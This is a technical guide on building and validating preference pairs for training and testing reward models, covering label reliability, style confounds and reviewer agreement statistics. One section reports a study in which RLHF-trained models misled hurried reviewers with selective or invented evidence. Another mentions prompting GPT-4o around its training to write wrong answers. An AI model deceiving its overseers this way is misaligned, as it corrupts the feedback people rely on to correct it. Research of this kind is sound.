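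Zeng and colleagues built the LLMBar benchmark this way. Each of its 419 pairs has one answer that follows the instruction and one that departs from it. The researchers took 100 pairs from existing datasets and repaired them where necessary. They built the other 319 to mislead AI judges. For most of these, they found a second instruction similar to the intended one. A weaker model answered the intended instruction, and a stronger source, usually a better model, answered the similar one. The second answer often reads better but does a different task. The researchers dropped candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, then read the rest themselves.

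Two members of the LLMBar team who had not selected the pairs judged a sample of 80 to test whether one answer in each pair was objectively better. They agreed on 75, or 94%. Agreement was 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two earlier datasets, and guessing would give 50%. With only 80 pairs, the true rate for LLMBar could plausibly be between about 86% and 97%, still far above both earlier datasets. However, the two judges were researchers who knew what the benchmark was for, and an ordinary reviewer might be more easily swayed by a polished but worse answer.

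In LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues deliberately made the incorrect answer more polished, which shows whether a judge is swayed by good writing. Wen, Niu and colleagues tried to keep polish equal in IF-RewardBench, so their design shows whether a judge notices a broken constraint.

Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks in which errors are easy to agree on. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, has 900 single answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, not pairs. The models had to write mathematics problems that met several requirements, check each part of a claim against supplied evidence, or decide whether a question was answerable. Fourteen university teachers and graduate students looked for errors under the four criteria. One person marked each answer and explained the errors, and another verified the result. The work took about 90 hours, or six minutes per case. Kamoi and colleagues removed only 3.8% of cases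 for being subjective or containing other kinds of error. This was a far smaller share than IF-RewardBench removed, though the two filters served different purposes.

Three experts later judged 210 of the cases and averaged 95.7 on the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a person finds with the share of that person's reported errors that are real. But they missed nearly one error in five on GPT-4's mathematics problems. That figure rests on 35 cases, but it shows that university-educated people given six minutes can miss errors even in material that requires only school mathematics.

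### Fluent and confident wrong answers

Reviewers with less time miss much more, and what they miss depends on how an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer confidently, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language, and added ordinary answers for comparison. Online workers checked 1,500 answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the task.

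| Style requested | Factual errors according to workers | Factual errors according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, about a tenth as many in confident answers, and more than half as many in cautious ones. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the workers reported. If this carries over to the Moon example, a confident tone is more likely to make workers miss an error than words such as "umbra" are.

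The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers and may be chance. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Neither problem explains why the workers reported so few errors overall. The workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair at a median rate of more than £13 an hour. That implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look anything up.

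Hosking and colleagues also found that workers rated an answer as less factual when it responded to a different request, although its facts were no worse. The workers' poor general impression of the answer had apparently affected their factuality ratings. People who looked for specific errors before scoring an answer overall gave scores that more closely reflected those errors. This supports asking about correctness first.

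Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for high-scoring answers, makes wrong answers more convincing. They compared two small models before and after this training. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

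| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Arguments that earlier reviewers found convincing | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions | Answers that Chatbot Arena users would prefer | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 percentage points |

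The models barely improved at the tasks, but reviewers approved their answers more often. In one case the reviewers did worse than chance. According to their comments, the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Reviewers were also more often confident when they accepted a wrong answer, so a rating of "certain" on the review form can't replace evidence that the answer is correct.

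The size of these effects depends on the study's harsh conditions. Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens properly, and rewarding a model for passing two simple tests encourages it to write programs that pass only simple tests. Wen, Zhong and colleagues show that hurried reviewers can become worse at judging a model trained to please, but they don't show how often this happens with other models or with reviewers who have enough time.

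Later evidence that reviewers readily accept answers is less direct. In the human check for IF-RewardBench, reviewers had an F1 score of 0.923 for recognising that an answer met a constraint and 0.744 for recognising that it didn't. Much of this gap arises because only a quarter of the verdicts concerned broken constraints, and F1 is lower for the rarer kind of verdict at the same error rate. A reviewer who made mistakes on 11% of both kinds would score about 0.92 and 0.80. The rest of the gap suggests that people still overlook faults somewhat more often than they invent them.

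The practical remedies mostly take time. Reviewers can see the reference solution or source before reading the answers, so that a persuasive argument isn't their introduction to the subject. The form can ask them to identify the wrong words and cite the source that confirms the key claim. The qualification test should include some confidently written wrong answers. The team should also time a few careful reviews before setting the pay, because a rate based on quick impressions will lead reviewers to rush.

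### How large the difference should be

When one answer is much more correct than the other, the pair is easier to check, reviewers agree on it, and its label is less likely to be wrong. If an AI judge's score for each answer can be off by one point, the scores may rank two answers in the wrong order when the true gap is one point, but not when it is four. Reliable labels matter because a reversed label can change a model several times as much as a correct one.

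The argument for subtle pairs is that a model learns little from a distinction it already makes. Strong models rarely produce nonsense, so contrasting nonsense with a good answer teaches them to avoid a mistake they seldom make. Easy pairs also become less useful as tests as AI judges improve. In 2023 the best AI judge got 82.8% of LLMBar's misleading pairs right, and by 2026 Wen, Niu and colleagues described that benchmark as close to saturated. Strict filters can worsen both problems because they tend to remove hard pairs first.

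In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 17 language models and had an AI judge score each answer from 0 to 9. They grouped pairs of answers by the gap between their scores, with the same number of pairs in each group, and trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model on each group with DPO. The model trained on gaps of 2 or 3 did best. Averaged over several benchmarks on a 100-point scale, it scored 1.29 points higher than the model trained on gaps of 1 and 5.42 points higher than the one trained on gaps of 4 or more. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it led the model trained on the widest gaps by 11.8 points and the one trained on the narrowest by only 0.2.

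On these figures, a contrast that is too obvious does more harm than one that is too small. But the scale ends at 9, so a gap of 4 means the rejected answer scored 5 or lower. The wide-gap group therefore contained many poor answers, and their low quality may have caused part of the loss.

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues kept the gaps between the paired answers similar and varied the score of the chosen answer. Training on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. This is the best evidence here against training on the better of two bad answers.

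He and colleagues also tested what happens when an answer's source reveals whether it was chosen or rejected. When the model's own answers were always chosen and other models' answers always rejected, the average on three benchmarks was 23.4. It was 15.9 with the roles reversed, and 29.4 when answers from either source could be chosen. The model probably learned to recognise the source instead of the quality. IF-RewardBench avoids this problem by taking all answers to an instruction from one model. For training, though, mixing sources worked slightly better than using one, provided that neither was always chosen.

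These experiments used an AI judge to score general quality, and nobody checked by hand whether the chosen answers were correct. The researchers got consistent results with another judge and other instructions, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one scoring model. But a single wrong digit might lower an answer's score by one point or eight, depending on the judge, so a moderate gap in scores doesn't mean that the rejected answer should be only slightly wrong.

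Much of the disagreement goes away once a team separates how sure reviewers are of the verdict from how different the answers are. The two plain Moon answers have the same length, tone and structure, and differ only in the cause they give. An informed reviewer will have no doubt about the verdict, yet a model has only the explanation to go on in getting the pair right. Pairs like this can be labeled reliably and are still useful for training. The simplest way to make them is to plant one error in a correct answer, but planted errors may not resemble the ones models make, and Kamoi and colleagues avoided them for that reason. Where a model makes real mistakes often enough, it is better to sample several answers from it and pair a correct one with one that is almost correct.

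## Checking that style differs as intended and suits the instruction

Pairing a correct answer with an almost correct one tests correctness alone only if the writing doesn't reveal which answer has the error. In other pairs, both answers are correct, but one is written in a way that suits the reader better. Reviewers check the same features of the writing in both kinds of pair, hoping to find no difference in the first kind and exactly one in the second.

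### Presence, difference and suitability

A style marker is an observable feature of how an answer is written. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a project on measuring style separately from content, lists and defines 40 of them. The table groups the markers that matter most in preference pairs.

| Marker | Signs to look for | Can a script measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, sentences, paragraphs | Yes |
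| Formatting | Headings, lists, bold type | Yes |
| Emoji, capitals, punctuation | How many there are | Yes |
| Reading difficulty | Long words, long sentences | Roughly |
| Formality | Slang and contractions, or impersonal wording | Partly |
| Confidence | "Certainly", or "might" and "perhaps" | Partly, with a word list |
| Warmth | Friendly or polite phrases | Poorly |
| Humour, sarcasm, metaphor | A meaning beyond the literal words | No |

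A reviewer asked whether "the style is right" must answer three questions: whether the style marker is present in an answer, whether the two answers differ in it, and whether it suits the instruction and the reader. The reviewer may say yes to one and no to another. For example, one of the markers in StyleDistance is the use of articles. Nearly every English sentence contains "a" or "the", so the marker is present in both sentences of a pair, and the pair differs only in how often articles occur.

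Two answers can also differ a great deal without either being suitable. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to be easy or hard to read for *EVALUESTEER*, a test of whether AI judges can follow a user's stated values and style preferences. The hard versions averaged a reading grade of 21.9 and the easy ones 10.8, so the rewriting clearly worked. But a text at grade 10.8 is meant for someone of about 16, so neither version would suit a seven-year-old.

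The reading grade comes from the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school year a reader needs to have reached:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Here are the counts for the four Moon answers.

| Answer | Words | Sentences | Words of seven letters or more | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 30 | 2 | 0 | 2.8 |
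| Correct and technical | 30 | 2 | 8 | 10.3 |
| Wrong and plain | 30 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Wrong and technical | 30 | 2 | 6 | 8.0 |

Of the two correct answers, the technical one uses long, specialised words such as "hemisphere" and the plain one uses none. The answers therefore differ in this style marker but not in length or formatting. Counts can't show whether the plain answer suits the reader, because every number in the table would stay the same if the instruction named an astronomy student instead of a seven-year-old.

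The table also shows a small flaw in the pair of technical answers: they should differ only in correctness, but the correct one is more than two grade levels harder to read. This hardly matters in a single pair. If correct answers were harder to read throughout a dataset, however, a model could learn to treat difficult wording as a sign of correctness.

### Matching and crossing

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models, shows that a small change in style can outweigh correctness. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

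Matching deals with this by giving both answers the same style, as in the two plain Moon answers. This keeps the bias out of the result, but a judge that strongly favours technical wording can still do well on matched pairs. Nor do matched pairs teach a reward model that already has this bias to reduce it.

To cross style with correctness, a developer writes the correct answer and the wrong answer in every style, then pairs each correct version with each wrong one. Style then favours the wrong answer as often as the correct one across the set, so it doesn't predict the label. The Moon answers give four such pairs, two of which match in style. A judge that always picks technical wording gets one of the other two right and one wrong, and the error reveals its bias. In training, the pair it gets wrong also produces the largest correction.

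Crossing style with correctness takes more writing, and each rewrite can introduce a new fault. For example, a summary of a wrong answer may leave out the error and so no longer be wrong. Reviewers should therefore check correctness again after the rewriting. Checking individual answers instead of pairs saves time, because three styles give six answers but nine pairs.

### RM-Bench's nine pairings

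Liu and colleagues applied crossing to chat, programming, mathematics and safety. For the chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then, under a prompt that got round its training, a version with factual errors. Reviewers checked that the first was correct and that the second contained an error, and the researchers dropped the question if either check failed. They dropped well over half of the 519 questions, keeping 183 according to the paper's text or 129 according to its table of statistics.

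GPT-4o tends to write long answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had it produce two further versions of each answer, one with the Markdown removed and one summarised. They then paired each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
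|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy group, the correct answer is also the longer or more heavily formatted one, so a bias towards that style helps. In the hard group, the same bias leads to the wrong answer. In the normal group, the two answers match in style.

A scorer that always chose the response with the richer style would get 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones. It would be guessing on normal pairs, so its average would be 50%, no better than chance. A scorer that ignored style and judged content correctly 70% of the time would get about 70% in every group. Style bias therefore shows up as a gap between the easy and hard scores, which can't be seen in the overall score.

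In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset. They then estimated how each training pair affected the model's results on RM-Bench, reweighted the pairs to try to reduce the style bias, and retrained the model.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only follows style (calculated) | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
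| Ignores style, 70% accurate (calculated) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Wang, Donoway and Murfet, original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Wang, Donoway and Murfet, new weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The overall score barely moved, but the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17. The loss on easy pairs is acceptable because the original model had been getting many of them right because of their style. When it relied less on style, it got more of the easy pairs wrong and more of the hard pairs right. Its score on normal pairs suggests that it became no better at judging content. However, the researchers chose the weights using RM-Bench's own groups, so some improvement on that benchmark was expected. On RewardBench 2, which they didn't use to set the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

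The separate cells are more informative than the three groups because they help distinguish a preference for length from a preference for formatting. A scorer that favors longer answers will fail when a concise correct answer is paired with a detailed wrong one, both in plain text. A scorer that favors Markdown will do worse when only the wrong answer uses it and both answers are equally detailed. These comparisons don't fully separate the two preferences, because the chat answers with Markdown were about a fifth longer than those without it.

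Even the matched pairs can differ in length. In the detailed chat pairs, the correct answers averaged 351 tokens and the wrong ones 406, so a scorer biased towards longer answers would also get some of the normal pairs wrong. The short versions of the chat answers averaged 40 tokens on both sides. Anyone who reports that pairs match in length should give the figures, preferably for individual pairs, since the averages can be equal even when the two answers in each pair differ greatly in length.

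### When the instruction asks for a style

If a user asks for a particular style, the reviewer has to decide whether the answer delivers it. "Child-friendly" is a poor basis for that decision because each reviewer will interpret it differently. A checkable description lists the markers of the style and the acceptable amount of each. It also separates the markers a script can count from those a reader must judge, which helps because style was among the hardest constraints for AI judges to verify in IF-RewardBench.

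| Vague request | Checkable description | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Two sentences and at most 40 words | Script |
| Easy to read | No word that a seven-year-old is unlikely to know, unless the answer explains it | Reviewer |
| Friendly | Includes the child with "you", "we" or "us" | Script finds the words, reviewer confirms |
| Confident | No "might", "perhaps" or "possibly" about the cause | Script finds the words, reviewer confirms |

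The correct, plain Moon answer meets all four. The technical one fails on "hemisphere" and on the friendly wording.

Ghate and colleagues' instructions for rewriting answers are a useful source of such descriptions. For a confident version, the model had to remove all hedging and use words such as "certainly". For a concise one, it had to cut repetition and shorten sentences. The instructions for a verbose version are less suitable, because the model had to keep the meaning unchanged but also add examples, background and consequences, all of which are confounds. Patel and colleagues were stricter when they had GPT-4 write sentence pairs. Both sentences had to contain the same information and be the same length. A good description likewise specifies what must stay the same. Even when length is the marker, it can require both answers to include the same facts.

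People also have conflicting tastes. If the instruction is only "Explain why the Moon seems to change shape", one reviewer may prefer a plain answer and another a technical one. Neither is wrong, but their labels cancel out in training. Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, adds style descriptions to the prompt, so that conflicting tastes become different instructions. The same two Moon answers would then appear in two pairs, with the plain answer preferred when the prompt asks for an explanation for a seven-year-old and the technical one preferred when it asks for an explanation for an astronomy student. Both labels are then correct, and the model can learn when each style is appropriate.

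Two such pairs also make a good test of a judge. A judge that always prefers technical wording gets one of them right, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If the team counts only cases where both answers are right, that judge scores zero, while guessing scores 25%.

There is decent evidence that stating a preference makes it easier to judge. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer meets a particular user's requirements and the other avoids them. Gemini-3-Flash picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of pairs without information about the user, and in 98% to 99% when given the user's history and written requirements. The same model had written the answers from those requirements, which probably made them easier for it to recognise.

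The description should also be short. In EVALUESTEER, the best judges chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, but more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements. The higher figure is partly a result of selection, because EVALUESTEER kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 was perfect under those conditions. The drop is still informative, since the full profile also contained the relevant statements.

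Reviewers need to know whether style or content takes priority when the two conflict, as the review form for the Moon example makes clear. Ghate and colleagues gave six judges one answer that fitted the user's values but was in the wrong style, and another that fitted the style but not the values. Without a stated priority, the judges favoured the right style by an average of about 33 points.

The team should write the style description before anyone labels the pair. Someone who writes it afterwards can fit it to whichever answer won, in which case it can't be used to check the label. The team also needs some pairs without a description, because many users never mention style and the model needs a sensible default for them.

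### How well people judge style

People do fairly well when they look for one defined marker in a short text. Patel and colleagues asked graduate students in a language-processing class whether a marker was present in sentences of roughly 10 to 30 words. The students saw a definition and could answer "yes", "no" or "possibly". The researchers averaged ten students' answers for each sentence, counting "possibly" as half a yes. For 92% of the sentences, the result matched what GPT-4 had been told to write.

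The 92% figure is for groups of ten. On average about eight of the ten agreed on a sentence, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was a moderate 0.55. If ten people split eight to two, two of them picked at random will agree only 64% of the time. A team with two reviewers per pair should expect agreement closer to 64% than to 92%, at least for the harder markers. The researchers point out that humour is subjective and that articles become rarer in the contrasting sentence rather than disappearing. Agreement on emoji or capitals is surely higher, so reporting agreement for each marker would be useful.

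The rule for counting answers was also a little lenient. A sentence meant to contain the marker passed even if its answers averaged exactly one half, so ten answers of "possibly" would have confirmed it.

Judging the overall style of a longer text is harder. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave three reviewers a sample of an author's writing, a request for a new text, and two responses from GPT-4o. The model had been shown a sample of the author's style for only one of the responses. The reviewers said which response covered the requested content better, which was closer to the author's style, and which they would use themselves. They judged 396 items, and judged 129 of them again a month later.

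| Question | Agreement | Agreement a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.779 | 0.736 |
| Style | 0.641 | 0.615 |
| Which response to use | 0.400 | 0.385 |

The order held in both rounds, which supports the researchers' conclusion that style is more subjective than content. But these figures are not corrected for chance, and the reviewers mostly said that both responses were similar. In the comparison with automatic measures, the researchers could use only the items on which a reviewer had picked one response, which left 91 for one reviewer, 35 for another and 43 for the third. If two people each answer "similar" at random four times out of five, they can be expected to agree on at least 64% of items. Much of the agreement on style may therefore come from reviewers both answering "similar".

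The reviewers may well have been right about that. GPT-4o often failed to copy features such as unusual capitalisation, slang and trailing dots, so some of the "personalised" responses were hardly personalised. GPT-4.1, the best automatic judge in the study, identified them only 68% of the time, compared with 81% when it had to tell two human authors apart. The study doesn't show how much of the difficulty arose because people missed the style and how much because the model didn't produce it. A validation would need better questions to fix the first problem and better pairs to fix the second.

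Together the two studies favour asking about named markers, for example "Which answer uses more everyday words?" If the form asks "Which has the better style?", reviewers have to decide for themselves what style means. The form should keep a "no difference" option, because that answer shows that a reviewer did not see the intended difference. If most reviewers choose it, the developer should make the contrast stronger before collecting more judgements.

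### Automatic checks

Counting takes the least effort of any check and should come before human review. For each marker, a script subtracts the rejected answer's count from the chosen answer's, and the team looks at how the differences are distributed. The team should also calculate how often the chosen answer is longer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier research that put this at 56% to 63% in open preference datasets, and that found a much stronger link between length and score in the reward models trained on them. A share above 50% shows that length predicts the label and that a model could use it. It doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since the longer answer may be better.

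Ghate and colleagues used word counts to confirm that their rewriting had worked. Verbose answers averaged 218 words and concise ones 49, and hedging words were about 23 times as frequent in the hesitant versions as in the confident ones. But the verbose answers also had longer sentences, averaging 28.2 words against 12.7, which alone adds about six school grades under the Flesch–Kincaid formula. This is a confound, because someone may prefer the concise version because it is easier to read rather than because it is shorter.

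A script also counts words without regard to context. "Seems" is on StyleDistance's list of words that signal uncertainty, so a script would wrongly mark both plain Moon answers as hesitant. The Moon's shape only seems to change, so a writer who removed the word to sound more confident would introduce an error.

Comparing one count at a time can miss a combination of small differences. To find these, a team can train a simple classifier to predict the chosen answers from style features alone. Ma and colleagues built two such classifiers to check whether style predicted the label in their pairs. One used how often each answer contained 150 common words with little content, such as "the" and "of". The other used the number of words and sentences, the average sentence length, the variety of vocabulary and the amount of punctuation. They trained both on 80% of the users and tested them on the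 rest.

The classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues correctly conclude that style does not reliably reveal the label, but 65% is clearly better than guessing. Six reward models they tested averaged 60% to 68% on the same benchmark, so a few crude style features predict the label almost as well as some reward models do. Those models may not rely on style, since they and the classifiers could be getting different pairs right. Comparing their mistakes pair by pair would show how much they overlap.

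A result near 50% would be reassuring only about the features the classifier received. Neither of these classifiers had a feature that identified emoji, for example. For pairs meant to differ in style, a classifier should succeed when it is given the intended marker and fail when it is given only the other markers.

In a paraphrase test, a model paraphrases every answer, and researchers check whether judges still prefer the same ones. Ma and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for the paraphrasing. A standard measure of word overlap between the two answers in a pair fell from 0.404 to 0.344, so the wording did change. The accuracy of the six reward models moved by at most 2.1 percentage points, so their preferences evidently didn't depend on particular phrases.

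The test can't rule out cues that survive rewriting. A long answer probably stays long, and one with five points probably keeps all five. The team should also count how many verdicts changed, because the average stays the same if as many pairs go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. And it has to confirm that the rewriting preserved the facts, because a paraphrase that swaps "umbra" for "darkness" may change more than the style.

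None of these tests shows that the answers are otherwise equal. Ma and colleagues say that their pairs differ only in how well they serve the user, but their reviewers rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower, on a five-point scale, for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The gap was about 3.4 points for the user's personal requirements, so the pairs differ mainly as intended. Anyone checking for other differences has to ask reviewers about them separately.

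Models that measure stylistic similarity cannot yet replace human readers. Patel and colleagues gave such models a sentence and two candidates, one in the same style on another subject and one with the same content in another style. On naturally written text, their own model picked the candidate with the matching style only 29% of the time and an earlier model 22%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both were mostly responding to content. In the study by Jangra and colleagues, no automatic measure agreed with the reviewers' choices at an alpha above about 0.10, though there were few choices to compare. For now, it is safer to use scripts only for features that can be counted and have people judge the rest.

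## Measuring how far reviewers agree

Two people who judge the same pair may disagree, so a team has at least two reviewers judge the same pairs independently and measures how often their verdicts match. The result depends on the formula as well as on the reviewers. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts compared the two reports in each of 5,651 pairs. The paper gives four figures for agreement on those same verdicts, 71.4%, 57.8%, 0.428 and 0.412.

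### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same judgement. With three reviewers, averaging this share over the three possible pairs gives the 71.4%. The 57.8% is the share of items on which all three experts chose the same report. It is lower because a two-to-one split counts as no agreement, even though two of the experts agreed. If a paper reports "agreement" among three or more reviewers without defining it, readers can't tell which measure was used.

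Raw agreement is easy to understand, but some of it happens by chance. Two people who each toss a coin to choose between two answers will agree on about half the pairs, so a figure of 71.4% is less impressive than it looks.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement of two reviewers after correcting for what their answer rates would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

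Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the product of the two reviewers' rates of choosing each option, summed over all options. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

Suppose two reviewers judge 100 pairs and agree on 80. If each picks Answer 1 half the time and Answer 2 the other half, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

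Now suppose they are accepting or rejecting a proposed label, and each accepts 90 of the 100. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is higher than the 0.80 they reached. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

| Out of 100 pairs | Choosing an answer | Accepting or rejecting a label |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Answer 1, or both accept | 40 | 80 |
| Both choose Answer 2, or both reject | 40 | 0 |
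| The reviewers differ | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Kappa is negative because the two reviewers never rejected the same label, as the zero in the last column shows. Each rejected ten labels, and two people who each rejected ten at random would be expected to share one rejection. If the team wanted a list of bad labels, these reviewers have not produced a reliable one. However, the negative sign depends on a single pair, since one shared rejection would have raised kappa to zero. Five would have raised it to 0.44.

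Both columns can describe the same verdicts. Suppose two reviewers choose between answers in random order without seeing the label, and a program later checks each choice against it. Each reviewer matches the label on 90 of 100 pairs, and the two agree on 80. If the team enters their choices as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", kappa is about 0.60. If it enters them as "matches the label" and "doesn't match", kappa is −0.11. The higher value measures whether the reviewers prefer the same answers, and the lower one measures whether they object to the same labels. Both are useful, but a report has to state which one it gives.

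Many papers compare kappa with a fixed scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. When reviewers use two options equally often, those thresholds correspond to raw agreement of 80% and 90%. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted. In the worked example, the same 80% agreement would pass or fail depending on how the team recorded it, which is a good reason for caution.

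### More reviewers, missing verdicts and graded answers

Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers who judge the same items. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of reviewers per item, who need not be the same people each time. For each item, it takes the share of reviewer pairs that agree. If $n$ reviewers judge item $i$ and $n_{ij}$ of them choose option $j$, that share is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

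With three reviewers, a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. The average over all items replaces $p_o$ in the kappa formula. The expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each option's share of all verdicts. In the study of research reports, the average was 0.714. If the experts chose the first and second report about equally often, the expected agreement is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.428, which matches the published value. The remaining figure, 0.412, is Cohen's kappa averaged over pairs of experts.

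Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The team chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a five-point scale with squared differences, a disagreement of one step counts as 1 and one between the two ends counts as 16. Alpha also works when some verdicts are missing or some items have more reviewers than others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study in which people rated how similar two answers were, used alpha because the scale had five ordered points and not everyone rated every pair.

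| Design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The same two reviewers judge every pair, and the options have no order | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two reviewers judge every pair on a graded scale | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement |
| Every pair has the same number of reviewers, and the options have no order | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some verdicts are missing, the number of reviewers varies, or several reviewers use a graded scale | Krippendorff's alpha |

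The Moon review form's question about the better answer has five graded options, plus "both unacceptable" and "cannot tell", which don't belong on that scale. A team can calculate alpha from the graded verdicts and treat the other two as missing data. It should then report how often reviewers chose them, because alpha will leave out any disagreement between someone who rejected both answers and someone who preferred one of them.

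None of these measures avoids the problem of lopsided verdicts. In the example where each reviewer accepts 90 labels, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also come to −0.11.

### When nearly every pair passes

*PairPref*, whose paired items are situations rather than answers, provides a real case. Its two reviewers answered several questions about the same 200 pairs.

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
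|---|---|---|
| Should the user's preference guide the answer in this situation? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the pair a properly controlled comparison? | 99.5% | 0.000 |
| Is the request natural and answerable here? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 100% | Undefined |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 87.72% | 0.728 |

One reviewer judged all 200 pairs to be properly controlled, and the other accepted 199. The agreement expected by chance is 1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005 = 0.995, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 0 whenever exactly one reviewer gives the same verdict throughout. If the other reviewer had accepted only 100 pairs, agreement would have fallen to 50% and kappa would still have been 0. When both reviewers accept everything, as they did for the validity of the preferences, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

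Reviewers had almost the same raw agreement on whether a preference should guide the answer, but kappa was 0.985. Each pair was designed to include one situation where the preference applied and one where it didn't, so reviewers had reason to answer "yes" and "no" about equally often.

Validation is prone to this problem because teams usually check labels they already expect to be good, often after other filters have removed the worst. Most items pass, so kappa depends on a few rejections. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on this paradox, warns that the paradox tends to appear once one verdict makes up more than 60% of the total. The effect is still small at that point. If two reviewers agree on 80% of pairs, kappa is 0.58 when each accepts 60% of them, 0.38 when each accepts 80%, and −0.11 when each accepts 90%.

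Other recent projects have had the same difficulty. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, kappa was 0.000 for some sets in which one reviewer gave the usual verdict every time. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for ratings of summary form, even though the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point.

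### What to report beside kappa

Gwet's AC1 is a common remedy that uses a different estimate of chance agreement. For two options, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the reviewers accept. With 80% raw agreement, AC1 is 0.60 when both reviewers accept half the items and 0.76 when both accept 90%. In *PairPref*, where one reviewer accepted 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, AC1 would be 0.995.

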